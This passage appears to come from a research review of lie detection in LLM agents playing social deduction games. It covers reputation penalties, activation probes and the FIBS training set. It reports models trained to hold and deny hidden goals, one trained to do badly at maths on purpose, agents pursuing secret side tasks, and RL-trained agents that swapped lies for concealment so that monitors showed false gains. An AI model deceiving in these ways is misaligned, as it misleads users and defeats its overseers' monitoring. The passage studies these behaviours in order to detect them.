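The reflection prompt, called SPARC, appears only after the merchant's reputation has fallen. It attributes the fall to whatever the merchant changed in its last listing and instructs the merchant to reverse that change. A version that stays in the prompt for later rounds produced the reductions in the table. When the reflection appeared only once, merchants went back to fabricating as soon as their reputation recovered.

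According to Yang and colleagues, this honesty is self-interested, because merchants stop fabricating only when it loses them sales. But the reflection prompt contains an instruction to undo the last change and doesn't mention honesty. A merchant that had just added a false claim could remove it to follow the instruction, not to protect its sales. The general advice controls for the presence of an extra note, but not for this instruction. Giving the reflection prompt to merchants whose reputation hadn't fallen would separate the two explanations. If they also removed their false claims, the instruction would explain most of the change.

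The penalty can still protect buyers from merchants that keep lying, because a low reputation reduces those merchants' sales. This is useful for a platform that can't control how merchants set up their agents. In training, the reward would connect fabrication with lost sales, so a developer wouldn't need the reflection prompt.

The same design would work in *Among Us*. After each game, the program could reveal the roles, ask every player whose statements had misled them, and base the penalty on those complaints alone. A developer could then use the log to count how many of Bo's lies went unpenalised and how often players complained about an honest mistake like Ana's, and try different tolerance bands before using complaints where no log exists.

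### Detectors that read a model's activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers inside a language model as it processes text. Once trained, it needs access to the model's internals but not a record of the world. A game can provide examples of lies for training a probe, or a setting for testing one trained on other data.

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did both with Phi-4, an open model, playing *Among Us*. They based their labels on scores from GPT-4o-mini instead of comparing statements with the engine's log. GPT-4o-mini read each player's role, memory, written reasoning and action, along with information about the game, and scored the action from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception. They then converted the scores to yes-or-no labels.

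They report the probes' accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest example. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Probe's training data | AUROC for lying in the game | AUROC for deception in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Contrasting honest and dishonest text from outside the game | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| *Among Us* games | 0.86 | 1.00 |

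The near-perfect scores for deception probably reflect the player's role more than what the player said. The prompt tells impostors their role, and the deception label correlated closely with that role. About 77% of the actions in the full test weren't speech. The probe trained on the game separated deceptive from honest actions perfectly but was worse at identifying lies, as would be expected if it were detecting impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might be picking up words associated with the role.

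The labels may also miss honest mistakes. Under GPT-4o-mini's instructions, lying is "purely about factual correctness", so Ana's slip should count as a lie. Yet GPT-4o-mini almost never labelled crew members' statements as lies, while QUACK's crews often made false claims about positions. The models and games differ, but a judge without a complete record of positions may have missed such mistakes.

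Outside the game, the probes failed on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions with correct and incorrect answers. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a model reading an incorrect answer isn't trying to deceive anyone, and they found that it often steered the answer back towards the truth. If they are right, the failure is desirable, because a detector that ignores honest mistakes wouldn't penalise a player for making one. They don't test this explanation by comparing mistakes with lies in the game. They also found that the probe responded to harmless uses of words like "suspicion", which honest crew members use constantly, but they don't report how many honest statements it would flag at a fixed threshold.

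With a log, the developer could run a better test by taking only impostors' statements and testing whether the probe can separate those that contradict what the speaker observed from those that don't. Every speaker would have the same role, so the probe couldn't succeed just by recognising impostors. Adding mistakes by crew members would show whether the probe could tell Ana's false alibi from Bo's.

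Role-play may cause a further problem, since Bo is playing a character who lies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested an established kind of truth probe on models playing characters who contradict the facts. The probe scored 0.63 and 0.61 on two versions of the test, which the paper describes as close to chance. Three changes improved the results: reading the model's activity at the end of its turn, formatting the training examples as conversations, and adding questions that forced the opposite answer. So one probe's failure on a kind of role-play doesn't mean every probe will fail on it.

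### A larger set of examples

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, including some from games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's code. The transcripts fall into 28 families of no more than 8,000 each, so a single family of games would make up at most 5% of the total. The results therefore provide little evidence of how useful game data would be on its own.

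Hollinsworth and colleagues look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes are false. For training, they use cases where the model's reply contradicts something earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a command. This uses what the transcript shows in place of what the model believes. Treating a claim as a lie when it contradicts a player's observations makes the same substitution, and both methods would count Ana's slip as a lie.

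About three quarters of the examples add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. If the model has just lied, the transcript might continue with "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes", which is false. If the first answer was honest, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, so the probe can't succeed by learning that one reply is always a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a newer model's verdicts to estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

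They then tested the probes on tasks very different from the games:

| Test | What the probe had to identify | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, agents using software tools | Steps towards a secret side task | 0.987 |
| BashArena, agents running computer commands | Steps towards a secret side task | 0.980 |
| Politically sensitive questions to Chinese models | False answers | At least 0.98, except for the smallest model |
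| Eight models trained to have and deny a hidden goal | False denials | 0.90 to 0.997 for five models; 0.83, 0.81 and 0.63 for the others |

In the first two tests, the best monitors that read only the agent's actions scored 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a strict threshold that flagged only 1% of innocent steps. At that threshold, the best probe for one large model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using Kimi K3, another large model. The innocent steps included those an agent took before starting its side task, so the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the agent had secret instructions.

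Hollinsworth and colleagues chose that threshold using the test data, so the false-positive rate might be higher on new tasks. Even at 1% per step, an honest agent taking 50 steps would have about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once, if errors on different steps were independent. The researchers warn that false positives may be a challenge in real use.

The hidden-goal test comes closest to having no game log, because a lie and an honest answer can look identical. Two models both deny having a goal that only one was trained to pursue. One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials while flagging 2% of honest ones. The ratio of these rates, 47, would easily meet the threshold for a workable penalty, but training against the probe could teach the model to evade it. And if only one denial in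 50 were false, about half of the flagged denials would be honest.

The same model also denied its goal to users of the free service, but the probe caught only 2% of those denials. Training had kept the model's normal behaviour with those users, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character it adopts with them doesn't believe it has the goal. They give a similar explanation for the model with a score of 0.63, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. That explanation has some support, because the score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. But if every missed lie can count as a sincere belief, no result could show that the probe had failed, so accepting this kind of explanation requires an independent test of what the model believes.

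A much simpler method, comparing the probabilities that the model itself gave to admitting and denying a lie, did about as well on the eight models. Its median score was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude true statements that mislead, so neither method would flag Bo's true remark about the Lab.

### What carries over from a game

A detector trained on many kinds of lies can work outside games. However, no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether training an agent with a penalty for lying in a game also makes it more honest on other tasks.

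He, Li and colleagues (2026) directly tested the opposite case, in which training rewards winning at games of deception. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on Werewolf and two other games with hidden roles. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward based on winning and losing and a deduction for badly formatted moves, but no term for honesty.

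The researchers tested each version on 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a known fault in a product. In this test, a partial lie means concealing the problem or avoiding the question.

| Version of the model | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
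| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Reinforcement learning reduced the assistant's false statements by about a third but didn't significantly change how truthful it was, because it mostly replaced them with evasion and concealment. A monitor that counted only false statements would show a large improvement in honesty, although users were no more likely to be told about the fault.

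The model's play changed in a similar way. Excluding Undercover, a word game in which the hidden players often described the other side's word as their own, the share of hidden players' speeches containing a known falsehood fell from 13% after imitation to 7% after 240 steps. Over the same period, the share accusing somebody they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. He and colleagues conclude that the agents came to prefer accusations that the game record can't refute. This resembles the predicted shift from claims about places to claims about motives, though no monitor was penalising false claims here. A monitor that knows every role could still flag a werewolf that accuses a player it knows is innocent, if the developer treated accusations as claims.

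The improvement after imitation is harder to attribute to games. The model imitated GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, and may have picked up their more candid style. Training it on the same models' answers to ordinary questions would show how much the games contributed. The whole test also involves only one small model, and another language model both played the user and judged the answers.

Some of what the model learned about deceiving seems to have been specific to its training opponent, Gemma 3 27B. Across six games, the model's win rate as a hidden player against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4% during the first 180 steps. Against Qwen3.8 27B, which it had never faced, the rate stayed at 37.5%. The model improved against both opponents when it played the side trying to find the hidden players.

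The AI-LieDar result may not generalise, because the prosecutors in Wei and colleagues' study carried over their fabrication of evidence to selling houses and giving nutritional advice. The rewards may explain the difference, since a prosecutor could raise the juror's belief by inventing convincing evidence, while a werewolf caught in a false claim risks losing the game.

To test whether honesty carries over to other settings, a developer could train three copies of a model in the same game. The first would be rewarded only for winning. The second would also lose points for statements that contradict its observations, and the third would also lose points, but at random and at the same average rate as the second. The developer would then test all three on MASK and AI-LieDar. If the second copy lied less than the third, the difference would be due to tying the penalty to lying, not just to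 losing points. Counting partial lies and refusals separately would show whether the second copy had become more truthful or only more careful about what it said.
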